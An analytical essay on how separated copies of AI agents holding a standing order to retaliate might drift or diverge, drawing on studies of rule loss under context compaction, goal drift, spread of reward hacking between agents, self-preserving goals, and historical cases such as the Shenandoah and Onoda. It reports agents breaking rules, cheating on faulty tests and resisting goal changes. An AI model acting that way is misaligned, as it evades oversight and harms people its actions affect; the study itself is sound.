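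Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tracked which rules are lost when an agent's context is repeatedly summarized. Their agents had to rebuild a program under three rules, given once in the first message: do not copy the original, do not use the internet, and do not base the new program on the old one. On average, the first summary omitted about one rule, the tenth about two and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the instructions for summarizing were to include constraints that should persist. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51. The cheating in these runs began before the first summary, so the lost rules did not start it.

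Summaries of real coding sessions did better, keeping 81 percent of the 269 constraints that users had stated. They dropped only 6 percent of the requirements about what to build, but 36 percent of the instructions about how to work and 37 percent of those about what to leave alone. A standing instruction also combines a task, such as "Impose the penalty on the attacker", with a limit, such as "only if you are more than 90 percent sure". If the same pattern holds, a copy's notes will lose the limits on retaliation before they lose the order to retaliate.

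Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested whether losing a rule changes what an agent does. Each session gave one of seven models a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, then ordinary work, then a request that would break the rule. No model broke a rule that was still in view. After compaction, which replaces earlier context with a summary, the models broke the rules in 30 percent of sessions. Chen also had a separate model check which summaries still contained the rule. There were no violations when the summary kept the rule, but the models broke it in 38 percent of sessions when the summary left it out.

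Violations rose by 50 percentage points for house rules, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 for prohibitions that models tend to respect anyway, such as the one on disclosing someone's social security number. The copies' 90 percent threshold is a house rule, since nothing in a model's training favors 90 percent over 80.

An agent's goals depend on the text it works from as well as its weights, so a copy that loses part of its instructions has undergone value drift. When Chen put a missing rule back into a summary, one model's violations fell from 60 percent to zero, though its weights had not changed. A copy that drifts this way can recover if it still has the original wording somewhere.

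A summary can also weaken a rule without dropping it. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how repeated summarising can shift the recorded strength of a preference. "Nine times as bad" might become "much worse" and then "worse", and a copy that had only the last version could not recover the original ratio.

A memory full of harmless tasks can change what an agent is willing to do. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let seven models build up memories of such tasks, with their weights frozen, and then gave them harmful requests. On one set of web-browsing requests, the rate of harmful compliance rose from 37 to 51 percent for GPT-4o and from 17 to 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the researchers replaced the memories with equally long but neutral instructions, the rates were 38 and 17 percent. They conclude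 that the content of the memories caused the change, because a record of completed tasks shows an agent how to get things done but not when to refuse. None of the models returned to its original level as the runs continued. Two copies could therefore come to differ in what they are willing to do because they spent their time apart on different tasks, such as running errands and keeping watch.

### Following its own example

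An agent's past actions can influence its next ones even if it has forgotten nothing. In their *Technical Report* on goal drift, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had four models manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, which sets an agent's role, told the model either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions. News articles and emails then argued for the other goal. The drift score measured how much less of its budget the agent put into suitable stocks than it did without this pressure. For example, a fall from 80 to 60 percent gave a score of 0.2. The researchers ran each condition 20 times.

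When the prompt only stated the goal, the models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 if the goal was profit and between 0.25 and 0.37 if it was low emissions. Calling it the model's "one and only goal" reduced drift considerably. But that wording was not enough in a harder version, in which the agent had to pursue the opposite goal temporarily before returning to its own. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a phase of only 16 rounds. In 240 such runs, drift never led Claude 3.5 Sonnet to buy the wrong stocks, even when the phase lasted 64 rounds. The models were generally better at no longer buying unsuitable stocks than at selling the ones they already held.

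Arike and colleagues then replaced the temporary phase with one long message repeating a single token. The original goal was just as far back in the text, but the models drifted much less. When they instead replaced the agent's own replies with random strings, drift grew with the number of strings. They infer that the models were mostly copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour, though they call the evidence only suggestive. If they are right, a copy that has correctly ignored a hundred false alarms may be more likely to ignore a real attack.

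Newer models resist the pressure to drift. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran a similar simulation for 30 rounds, and every model except GPT-4o mini stayed close to zero drift. They then gave the newer models the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and had them continue it for ten rounds. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly continued the drift. The reasoning versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually recognised the right goal but did not fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to it, and only GPT-5.1 did so in a harder version where the record included a 32-round temporary goal.

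The effect was weaker in a second simulation, in which the agent had to put insured patients first in an emergency room. Only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably after taking over a record of an agent drifting under pressure. Menon and colleagues suggest that this task may have been easier because it amounted to sorting a list.

Separated copies are unlikely to inherit a weaker model's history, but each has its own. Menon and colleagues also had single models pursue profit for 15 rounds, then changed the goal in the system prompt to low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, as did the reasoning version of Claude in most runs. If a coordinator regained contact with a copy and changed its orders, the copy might therefore keep pursuing its old goal.

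### Drift towards trained values

When an instruction conflicts with something a model learned in training, the model tends to drift towards its training. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 tasks in a row. A rule in the system prompt favoured one value over another, and comments in the code argued for the opposite. They ran each setup ten times.

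When the rule favoured speed and the comments favoured security, GPT-5 mini broke the rule more and more often, and by the ninth task it did so in every run. It drifted little when the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 also often disobeyed a rule not to anonymise personal data, but almost never disobeyed a rule to anonymise it. Grok Code Fast 1 drifted in the opposite direction, giving up privacy when the comments called for more useful data.

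Copies share their training, so this kind of drift would tend to move them all in the same direction, and they could keep agreeing with one another while moving away from the originator. An order to harm someone probably conflicts with what most developers train into their models, so the copies would most likely drift towards holding back. However, the agents that Saebo and colleagues tested drifted much more when comments urged them to, and separated copies would meet different surroundings, so they could drift differently. One might find appeals for mercy in its records and another only reports of the damage. The study tested three pairs of values on small programs, and none of its rules concerned anything like retaliation.

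### Habits picked up from other agents

A copy separated from the other copies may still work alongside other agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to study how cheating spreads between agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that only a forbidden trick could pass. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault.

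Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7 percent of the time when working alone. In teams with a shared record of past work, 94 percent of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted went on to cheat. Rejecting cheats only partly prevented copying. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record copied it.

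Vaid also planted one persistent cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. The share of cheats grew from 11 to 30 percent in three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12 percent when they posted warnings. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

Seeing a cheat accepted is evidence that the graders allow it, so some of these agents may have changed their beliefs about the graders rather than their values. But seeing one rejected is evidence that the graders don't allow it, which suggests that this explanation is incomplete. Vaid proposes that the agents also found a working method in the record and used it.

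In another of the experiments, all 84 agents copied an accepted cheat when the record presented it as a teammate's work, and 72 of 84 copied it when the record presented it as their own earlier attempt. A copy with no neighbours that breaks a rule once without consequence could therefore be led by its own record to break it again.

### Training on local experience

All the agents in these experiments had frozen weights. If each copy instead kept training on what it encountered, the changes would be stored in its weights, and restoring the original text would not remove them. *Artificial Id* (2026) goes further and proposes a separate drive that changes as the agent operates and can influence whether it continues, stops or takes a different course. One suggested use is defensive cybersecurity where infrastructure may fail or come under attack, a situation much like that of a separated copy.

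*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes a simulation that models drift as diffusion, the process by which random motion gradually spreads particles apart. Agents that learned continuously diverged significantly after about 1,000 interactions, and they diverged faster when their experience was more varied. The survey gives this figure only as an order of magnitude. In the simplest kind of diffusion, the typical gap between two copies grows with the square root of time, so copies separated for four times as long would typically be twice as far apart. If something kept pulling each copy back towards its starting values, the gap would stop growing.

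Local training can also help an agent keep its goal. In *Memory Depth, Not Memory Access*, Han (2026) tested two very small models, GPT-2 and TinyLlama, by writing a few selected experiences into a small set of added weights, with only two or three updates for every 200 events. After Han cleared the working context, these agents kept pursuing their goal better than agents that could only look up their past, although the lookup agents recalled facts better. But each copy would select from different experiences, so the same method could entrench different goals in different copies.

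### Goals that say "me"

Some differences in aim exist from the moment of copying, before any drift in values. The instruction "keep me running" is worded the same in every copy, but "me" refers to A in copy A and to B in copy B. If A and B reach a station with enough power for only one of them, this instruction makes them compete for it. "Keep the coordinator running" avoids this problem because "the coordinator" refers to the same thing in every copy.

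A goal of this kind can also prevent retaliation. Suppose the originator intended an unanswered attack to count as a loss of 1 and a mistaken retaliation as a loss of 9. A copy that keeps these values but adds a loss of *c* for the danger to itself if it strikes will retaliate only if the probability of an attack exceeds (9 + *c*)/10. If *c* is 0.5, the threshold is 95 percent. If *c* is 1 or more, no evidence is enough to make the copy retaliate.

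Shulman distinguishes an agent's "copy-descendants", copies made from it later, from its "copy-siblings", copies of the same ancestor. An agent might regard a descendant as a continuation of itself without caring about a sibling. But Shulman points out that even an agent that cares only about its own descendants has a reason to make them care about one another. If A creates B and C and cares about them equally, A will probably get more of what it wants if B and C also care about each other equally.

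He also shows how self-concern affects the threat of retaliation. Suppose each of two powers could completely destroy the other by striking first, but the reply would kill 90 percent of the attacker's own inhabitants. If the inhabitants each care about their own survival, a first strike is a disaster for them. If they are copies that care only about the group, and the group can quickly replace them, the loss is no worse than routine deletion, so the same threat may not deter them.

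Shulman suggests preventing divergence by regularly replacing working copies with fresh ones from a saved state. Hanson objects that the replacements would lack whatever each copy had learned about its own task, and that there may be no easy way to merge those lessons into one mind. He also expects the parts of any large system to develop different values as they adapt to local conditions, and thinks that finding and removing the differences could take a lot of resources. Both were writing about copied human minds, which would have human self-concern. A language model might have much less of it, or its instructions might give it some, for example by telling it to protect itself until it completes its mission.

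### When the old concepts disappear

A copy's goal can also become unclear because the copy has learned something. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent whose goal refers to things in its *ontology*, its model of what exists and what states the world can be in. If the agent adopts a more accurate ontology that doesn't contain those things, its goal is no longer well defined, which de Blanc calls an *ontological crisis*. His example is an agent that understands classical physics and has the goal of maintaining a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it must work out what it is supposed to maintain.

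De Blanc proposes translating each state in the new ontology into a probability distribution over states in the old one. The value of a new state is then the average value of the old states it might correspond to. A good translation makes the two models' predictions about what will follow from an action and what the agent will see match as closely as possible.

De Blanc tried this on an agent whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four squares, then discovers it has five. The table shows the best translation his program found in ten attempts, and the value of each new square under two goals. The second goal is an added illustration.

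| New square | Old square | Value if the goal is old square 4 | Value if the goal is old square 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal survives because the right-hand end of the old corridor corresponds to the right-hand end of the new one. However, the program began each search from random values and found several translations that no small adjustment could improve. Two copies that had the same goal and made the same discovery might therefore settle on different translations if they searched separately. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says it would be impractical for large ontologies.

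The same problem could affect the standing instruction, which assumes that every attack has an attacker, a party that decided to carry it out. Suppose A and B discover that a swarm of AI agents made the attack and that nobody ordered it. X's computers ran 60 percent of the swarm, and Y's ran the rest. Copy A interprets "the attacker" according to these shares, so it treats X as 60 percent the attacker. It values punishing a guilty party at 1 and an innocent one at −9, so punishing X is worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 9 = −3, and A holds back. Copy B punishes X because X wrote the software from which the swarm grew.

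A and B agree on every fact, and each still has the originator's values for every situation the originator considered. Evidence about what the originator meant might not settle their disagreement, because the originator also had the old picture of the world. A language model might not notice the crisis, because its goal is in words and it could read "attacker" in whatever way its context suggested.

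An agent can avoid ontological crises if its goal is defined in terms of its inputs, which stay the same when its theories change. The rule "Retaliate if no signed message arrives for 90 days" would keep its meaning whatever a copy learned about the world. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the inputs are only a proxy for what the agent's builders care about. For example, a copy following that rule would attack someone if its receiver broke.

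### From short tests to long separations

These experiments were much shorter than the separations an originator would have to plan for. The runs by Arike and colleagues lasted little more than 100,000 tokens, those by Saebo and colleagues covered 12 tasks, and Vaid's networks worked on each problem for five rounds. A copy that wrote a 500-token log entry every hour would produce about 4.4 million tokens in a year. If it compacted its context every 160,000 to 380,000 tokens, the range that Salle and colleagues tested, it would do so 12 to 27 times. After that many compactions, the agents in their tests had lost an average of two or more of their three rules. So a copy could lose many of its orders even in a quiet year, unless it could reread them.

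A smooth curve fitted to the short runs would also be a poor guide to longer ones. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) discusses Vending-Bench, in which agents manage a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model broke down in some runs and rarely recovered. The breakdowns were not clearly related to how full the context was. If each of three copies independently had a 10 percent chance of such a breakdown, the chance of at least one breaking down would be 27 percent. Most of the copies might hardly change while one changed drastically.

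In other ways the tests may exaggerate drift. Arike, Saebo and their colleagues exposed their agents to steady arguments for the opposite goal. A copy in a quiet place might never encounter such arguments unless an enemy could reach it. The agents also chose between only two goals, and the correct one was fairly obvious. It is hard to say whether a more ambiguous task would produce more drift or just make it harder to see. Menon and colleagues also found signs in some transcripts that models suspected they were being tested, which may have affected their behavior.

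Copies would probably drift little if their weights stayed frozen. A frozen copy given its original text has the same tendencies after five years as on the first day, so lasting change can come only through the text it is given. Protecting that text may therefore prevent most drift. When Chen put a house rule in a system message that compaction left untouched, violations did not increase, but they rose by 33 to 50 percentage points when the rule arrived in a tool's output, a stored memory or a user's message.

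Vaid's results also suggest that bad habits may not last. In a single conversation, 70 percent of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. In the networks, all 3,055 agents obeyed the rule on a second problem. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

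But protecting the text is not always enough. The agents that Saebo and colleagues tested broke rules in their system prompts, as did several models that Menon and colleagues gave a drifted history. *Always-On Agents* (2026) notes that agents with frozen weights still get worse over time as they compress, revise and maintain their memories, and as new memories interfere with old ones. Restoring an agent's instructions may not undo this. In *Layered Mutability* (2026), agents that had changed their self-descriptions did not return to their earlier behaviour when the researchers restored the original description, possibly because memories formed in the meantime preserved the change.

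Later models have generally resisted drift better than earlier ones, so copies made today might drift less than most of those in the experiments. But a copy with frozen weights also keeps any weakness it had when it left, and its developers cannot correct that weakness during separation. There is much less evidence about copies that continue to train on their own experience, mainly a simulation and Han's tests on two very small models.

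## What do the original instructions require once circumstances have changed?

Suppose A, B and C have kept the originator's values, weigh evidence as they did on the first day, and have all read the same file. They can still disagree about what to do. The standing instruction tells them to impose a penalty on the attacker if an attack has destroyed the coordinator, but the originator wrote it for the world as it stood before separation. Any of these events could leave the copies unsure how it applies:

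1. Nobody attacked the coordinator. Its owner shut it down to save money.
2. X destroyed the coordinator, and then X's citizens overthrew the government that had ordered the attack.
3. X destroyed the coordinator, and then the originator made peace with X.
4. X destroyed the coordinator, and then the originator withdrew the order, but the message never arrived.

The copies know what happened in the first three cases, but in the fourth they know about the attack and not the withdrawal. Suppose A follows the words of the order, B follows its purpose, and C does what it thinks the originator would tell it to do if it could ask now.

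### Following the words

Courts have held human agents to A's standard. In an 1806 opinion, US Chief Justice John Marshall called it a plain principle of law that an agent must follow the orders of the person it acts for, and must answer for any harm that comes from departing from them, however good its motives. But the case before him depended on what a letter of 1798 meant, so he had to interpret the letter before he could apply the principle.

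A handles the situation well when the owner shuts the coordinator down, because an owner who switches off its own machine has not attacked it. This depends on the originator's wording. A rule such as "retaliate if no signed message arrives for 90 days" would require A to punish someone for a routine shutdown.

After the revolution in X, A has to decide what "the attacker" means. International law generally treats a state as the same state when its government changes. If A follows that rule, it penalises X, including the citizens who removed the people responsible. If "the attacker" means the government, A should look for the former ministers, wherever they now live.

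Peace is easier for A to deal with, but the result is worse. The order has no exception for peace, so A strikes X and may restart the war. A also retaliates in the fourth case, because its only instructions still require it to.

At least X can predict what A will do, which makes a threat more likely to deter X. Nobody can talk A out of imposing the penalty by arguing about what the originator really wanted.

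### Following the purpose

Armed forces have the most developed version of B's approach, which they call *commander's intent*. The idea grew out of Prussian practice in the nineteenth century. Under current US doctrine, a commander states the purpose of an operation and the situation it should produce, so that subordinates can act without further orders when the plan fails. Suppose an officer has orders to hold a bridge so that the enemy cannot cross a river. If the enemy starts crossing at a ford downstream, the officer should move troops to the ford, even though the order mentioned only the bridge.

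The standing instruction doesn't state a purpose, so B has to infer one. The obvious candidate is to deter attacks by making possible attackers expect a penalty. The originator was not trying to deter an owner from deciding to save money, so B holds back in the first case.

Deterrence alone does not clearly determine whether B should penalise X after the revolution, because either policy could discourage attacks. If B penalises X, future governments will learn that their country cannot escape a penalty by replacing them. If B spares X, citizens of a country that has attacked will have a reason to overthrow those responsible.

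The peace raises a similar problem, because an order can serve several purposes, each a means to the next. The penalty is meant to deter attacks, deterrence to keep the coordinator safe, and the coordinator's safety to serve the originator's wider interests. If B considers only deterrence, it may strike X to show that attackers are always punished. If it considers the originator's wider interests, it will respect the peace. Two copies could therefore both follow the order's purpose and still disagree. A copy that always looked to the widest purpose could also justify almost anything it thought good for the originator.

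Under commander's intent, the commander limits this freedom by writing down the purpose at a particular level, usually that of the operation rather than the whole war. An originator could do the same by adding a sentence such as "The purpose of the penalty is to deter attacks, and it lapses if we make peace." This would settle the third case, but only if the originator had thought of it beforehand. Officers can also usually expect a living commander to correct a bad guess when contact returns, but B may never have that chance.

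In the fourth case B retaliates, as A does, because nothing it knows suggests that the purpose has lapsed.

### Asking what the originator would say now

C responds most sensibly to the peace, since an originator that has just signed a treaty would hardly want its copies to break it. After the revolution, C's response depends on how well it knows the originator. In the first case, C would normally hold back. But the originator may itself be an AI, and may be the same system as the coordinator. If its owner has shut it down against its wishes, C might reach the disturbing conclusion that the originator would want the owner punished.

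C is also the only one of the three that would allow for a withdrawal it has not heard about. Suppose C is certain that X attacked, and considers retaliating after a withdrawal no better than retaliating when there was no attack. It should strike only if it is more than 90 percent sure that the order still stands. If C thinks there is a 10 percent chance each year that the originator withdraws the order, it will be 90 percent sure after one year and 59 percent sure after five. If the yearly chance is 2 percent, C will stay more than 90 percent sure for five years. The originator is unlikely to have told the copies which figure to use.

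C's method has a deeper flaw when the order is to retaliate. Automating retaliation is meant to stop an attacker from gambling that the survivors will hold back. Because C bases its decision on what the survivors would say, an attacker again has reason to take that gamble.

It may also be unclear whose present opinion counts. If X forced the originator to make peace, the originator would tell the copies to stop, but before the attack it might have told them to ignore anything it said under threat. Because C cannot really ask the originator, it may mistake its own opinion for the originator's. A stored original could help only partly, since it too would have to guess what the originator now thinks. The "own judgement" option that Peter Hennessy lists for Britain's letters of last resort goes further by letting the commander do what he thinks best.

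| Event | A: words | B: purpose | C: what the originator would say now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner shut the coordinator down | No penalty | No penalty | No penalty, unless the originator is the system that the owner shut down |
| X's government overthrown | Punish X, or only its former ministers | Unclear | Depends on what C knows of the originator |
| Originator made peace | Punish X | Depends on how widely B defines the purpose | No penalty, unless X forced the peace |
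| Order withdrawn, message lost | Punish X | Punish X | Depends on how likely C thinks a withdrawal is |

### The *Shenandoah*, 1865

A Confederate warship faced something close to the fourth case at the end of the American Civil War. James Bulloch, the Confederacy's naval agent in Liverpool, sent the *Shenandoah* to sea in October 1864 under James Waddell. According to Smithsonian magazine's *A Confederate Raider Fired the Final Shots of the Civil War*, Bulloch told Waddell that his ultimate aim must be to destroy New England's whaling fleet, and warned him that he would be isolated from his countrymen. In *The Cruise of the Shenandoah* (1907), William Whittle, the ship's second in command, writes that such raids were meant to deprive Northern owners of their ships, raise the price of insurance and draw US warships away to protect trade. He adds that the plan could only be an outline, to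 be shaped by events.

The *Shenandoah* reached the whalers of the Bering Sea on 22 June 1865. Robert E. Lee had surrendered the Confederacy's main army on 9 April, and US forces had captured its president, Jefferson Davis, on 10 May. The first whalers the *Shenandoah* captured there carried newspapers from San Francisco, the latest dated 17 or 22 April, depending on the account. Waddell's officers could therefore read about Lee's surrender but not about Davis's capture.

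They disagreed about what they read. Emerging Civil War's *Ending The War* quotes their journals. Whittle accepted the reports that Charleston, Savannah and even Richmond, the capital, had fallen, because he had expected those losses. But he wrote of Lee's surrender, "I do not believe one single word", and blamed the report on the enemy's "propensities for falsehood". The ship's surgeon, Charles Lining, asked how he could help believing it when the papers had printed the two commanding generals' letters to each other.

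Whittle had some reason for doubt. According to Emerging Civil War's *Confederates Invade San Francisco?* (2018), some newspapers reported that Lee had joined another Confederate army for an indecisive battle. The captured captains also disagreed about whether the war was over. One thought the South was still fighting but would eventually give in. The captain of the *Milo* said the war was over, according to *North Carolina Troops, 1861-'65*, but he had no documents to prove it when Waddell demanded them.

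In his memoir, Whittle also notes that eight men from the captured ships enlisted on the *Shenandoah*, which he takes as a sign that they did not believe the war had ended. But William Temple, a sailor on the ship, later swore that its officers recruited prisoners by offering to release them from irons and pay them good wages. Prisoners offered those terms might have enlisted whatever they believed about the war.

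Waddell relied on a proclamation by Davis that appeared in the same papers. Whittle remembered it as a statement that the surrender would only lead to a more vigorous war. But Davis issued it on 4 April, five days before Lee surrendered, and wrote it about the loss of Richmond. He argued that the army no longer had to guard the city and was now "free to move from point to point". He meant Lee's army, so if the reports of the surrender were true, the proclamation's main reason for hope was gone. Waddell treated an old statement of his government's wishes as an answer to newer events, and a separated copy of an AI could easily do the same with the last message it received.

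The surrender of Lee's army did not have to end the Civil War. *The Confederacy and the Transvaal* (1901) says continuing was certainly practicable, and that European opinion held nobody could conquer the Confederacy. An officer could believe the reports of Lee's surrender and still think his own orders applied.

In the week from 22 to 28 June, the *Shenandoah* took 24 whaling ships, eleven of them on the last day. (U.S. Naval Institute's *Last Confederate Raider* gives 25 for the week.) The crew burned most of them and released a few to carry the prisoners away, on *bond*, a promise by the owner to pay a ransom later. Over the whole cruise, the ship made 38 captures and destroyed 32.

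Bulloch had already written to Waddell on 19 June, ordering him to end all attacks on US property. US Secretary of State William Seward forwarded a copy of the letter to his minister in London in *Mr. Seward to Mr. Adams*. In the letter, Bulloch admitted that he didn't know where the ship was or what condition it was in, so he couldn't say what Waddell should do with it. He told Waddell to consult an earlier letter and otherwise use his discretion. James Mason, the Confederacy's representative in Britain, asked the British government to send the order through its consuls in Nagasaki, Shanghai and Hawaii. Britain agreed on 22 June, the day the *Shenandoah* took its first whalers in the Bering Sea, but the order never reached Waddell.

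Bulloch's authority to give the order was doubtful, since the government that had appointed him no longer existed. In *Mr. Adams to Mr. Seward*, Charles Francis Adams, the US minister in London, complained that by forwarding the letter Britain had recognised Bulloch's power over the ship: "The power to prevent certainly implies the previous existence of a power to control." Similarly, if the originator of a set of AI copies collapsed, the people best placed to call the copies off might no longer have the authority to do so.

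On 2 August the *Shenandoah* stopped the *Barracouta*, a British ship 13 days out of San Francisco. The British captain was surprised to be asked about the war, and his newspapers confirmed that the Confederacy had collapsed. "Coming as it did from an Englishman, we could not doubt its accuracy," Whittle wrote. Waddell stowed the guns below deck that day and sailed 17,000 miles to Liverpool, where he surrendered the ship to Britain on 6 November. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the officers still questioned the pilot who came aboard, hoping there had been some mistake.

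Waddell's opponents did not accept that he first learned the truth in August. In another dispatch headed *Mr. Adams to Mr. Seward*, Adams reports sending Temple's sworn statement to the British foreign secretary, Lord Clarendon, in December. Temple said that the crew of the *Susan Abigail* told the Confederates in June that Lee had surrendered and the war was over, and the US consul in Liverpool counted nineteen captures after that. The consul was collecting evidence for American claims against Britain, so he had a reason to look for such a witness. But the two sides mostly agree about what the officers heard, and disagree about whether it was enough to oblige them to stop. When Waddell said he had received no reliable information before August, The Spectator, a London weekly, took him to mean "information on which he chose to rely".

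Waddell may have half believed the reports. Midshipman John Mason wrote in his journal that after leaving the Arctic, the ship kept well away from the routes of the mail steamers and the China trade, and that he would have liked to try for more captures. But Whittle wrote in his memoir that they hoped to meet such ships. If Mason was right about the course, Waddell had begun to hold back before he received news he accepted.

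The number of ships that Waddell took without authority depends on when his orders lapsed. The Spectator held that no Southern government existed after Davis's capture on 10 May. The *Shenandoah* took 25 ships after that date, 24 after Bulloch signed his order, and none after Waddell accepted the news. The British government's lawyers in effect used the last of these dates. According to Emerging Civil War's *Captain James Waddell of CSS Shenandoah* (2025), they found no grounds for a piracy charge, based on Waddell's account of the facts and without evidence to the contrary. The government also badly wanted the matter to end quietly, but the lawyers' view fits the usual rule in agency law that the withdrawal of an agent's authority takes effect once the agent has notice of it.

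That rule is fair to the agent, but it doesn't help the owners of the burned ships. If copies retaliate on an order the originator has withdrawn, nobody has to blame the copies, but their victims will have suffered for a policy that no longer exists.

### Four men on Lubang

Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese intelligence officer, fought on for far longer. The army sent him to the Philippine island of Lubang in December 1944 with orders to destroy its pier and airfield. It also ordered him not to surrender in any circumstances, according to David Langbart's *Onoda of the Jungle*. American troops took the island in 1945, and Onoda hid in the forest with three other soldiers, Yuichi Akatsu, Shoichi Shimada and Kinshichi Kozuka.

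All four were under the same army's orders, lived in the same forest and saw much the same evidence. In the autumn of 1945 they found a leaflet announcing that the war had ended on 15 August. They decided it was enemy propaganda, partly because someone had recently shot at them, which they thought would not happen in peacetime. Later leaflets carried a surrender order from General Yamashita, who had commanded the Japanese army in the Philippines, and in 1952 an aircraft dropped letters and photographs from their families. The men still on the island thought these were tricks too. According to the Inquirer's *Hiroo Onoda* (2014), Onoda wrote after his return that he had convinced himself and the others that every attempt to bring them out was an enemy ploy.

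The men helped produce the evidence that misled them. They took food and equipment from farmers and fired at people who came looking for them, so the police and soldiers hunted them, and the hunt looked like a war. A copy that has retaliated against X could be misled in the same way, because X would probably strike back and the copy could take that as proof that the war was still going on.

Akatsu walked away in 1949 and surrendered the following year. The remaining three treated his departure as a threat to their security rather than a reason to reconsider, and became more careful. Shimada died in a shooting in 1954 and Kozuka in another in 1972, leaving Onoda alone. The Inquirer cites reports that the group killed several people on the island and wounded dozens.

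In February 1974 a Japanese traveller, Norio Suzuki, found Onoda and told him the war was over. Onoda said he would stop only on the orders of a superior officer. Suzuki went home and returned with Yoshimi Taniguchi, Onoda's former commander, who had become a bookseller. In March Taniguchi read out an order relieving Onoda of duty, and Onoda surrendered.

Onoda cared more about whether an order was genuine than about the rank of whoever gave it. Yamashita far outranked Taniguchi, but anyone with a printing press could have put Yamashita's name on a leaflet, while an enemy would have struggled to produce Taniguchi in person. This test protected Onoda from forgeries but made him depend on one man. If Taniguchi had died in the war, perhaps nobody could have called Onoda off.

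If Onoda had accepted that the war was over, the three ways of reading his order would have given him different answers. By its words, an order never to surrender has no end date. Its purpose, to help Japan win, had disappeared in August 1945, and the army that gave it would then have told him to go home. But he followed the order's wording and also rejected the news that the war had ended, so neither of the other readings led him to stop.

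### How much proof should a cancellation need?

A copy that doubts every cancellation, as Onoda nearly did, cannot be recalled, but if it accepts every cancellation, X can disarm it by sending a false one. How readily a copy should accept a cancellation depends on how often a real one would get through and how often an enemy would send a false one.

Suppose C is certain that X attacked and thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the originator has withdrawn the order. C then receives an unsigned message telling it to stand down. If the originator had withdrawn the order, C would receive such a message 60 percent of the time. If not, X would forge one 20 percent of the time. The message is three times as likely if the order was withdrawn, so the odds of withdrawal rise from 5:95 to 15:95, a probability of about 14 percent.

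C is still 86 percent sure the message is a lie, but that is below its 90 percent threshold, so it should stand down. An originator that sets a high threshold because it fears mistakes makes its copies easy to disarm. On these figures, X could send a false message after as many as 28 percent of its attacks and C would obey it every time.

If X forged messages more often, C would stop believing them. At a forgery rate of 40 percent, the ratio is 1.5 and the probability of a real withdrawal is only about 7 percent, so C would retaliate even if the message were genuine, because it cannot tell genuine messages from forged ones. X can therefore do harm without fooling the copies, by sending so many false cancellations that they ignore a true one.

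Digital signatures are the obvious remedy. The originator signs its messages with a secret key, and each copy carries the matching public key, which can check signatures but not produce them, so an enemy that captures one copy still can't forge orders to the others. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that X could forge a signature, a signed cancellation raises the probability C assigns to a withdrawal from 5 to 97 percent.

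But the copies will need this protection most after an attack on the coordinator, and X may have taken the secret key in that attack. If C thinks there is a 30 percent chance that X has the key and would use it to send a false cancellation, the ratio falls to 2 and the probability to just under 10 percent. C would then retaliate even though the signature was valid. The originator could keep the key somewhere else, or require signatures from several people in different places. Each extra signature makes forgery harder, but it also makes a genuine cancellation more likely to fail because one of the signatories is dead.

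An expiry date can end an instruction without any message. If the standing instruction lapsed after two years unless the originator renewed it, copies with accurate clocks would all stop at the same time. Such an order would have released Onoda in the 1940s. But the originator cannot renew the order while the copies are cut off, so X could attack, keep the links down, and wait for the date to pass.

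### Where copies differ from Waddell and Onoda

Onoda could recognise Taniguchi, but a copy should be far less willing to trust a face or a voice, because software can now imitate both convincingly. A copy can check a digital signature, which nobody on Lubang could have done. It is therefore likely to be better than a soldier at recognising a message signed with the right key, but worse at recognising a genuine message that is unsigned. If the originator had lost its key in the attack and had to rely on persuasion, the copy would have to judge its words without most of the clues that people use.

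Personal danger also affected what the men did. Once Waddell believed the news, he had good reason to stop, because he and his officers could now hang as pirates. The same danger explains why he sailed for Liverpool and not the nearest American port. A copy need not fear punishment or miss its family, and its originator may have designed it not to. Onoda's war would have ended with his death if Taniguchi had not come. A copy does not age, so with power and spare parts it could wait much longer for an order, even if nobody was left to give it.

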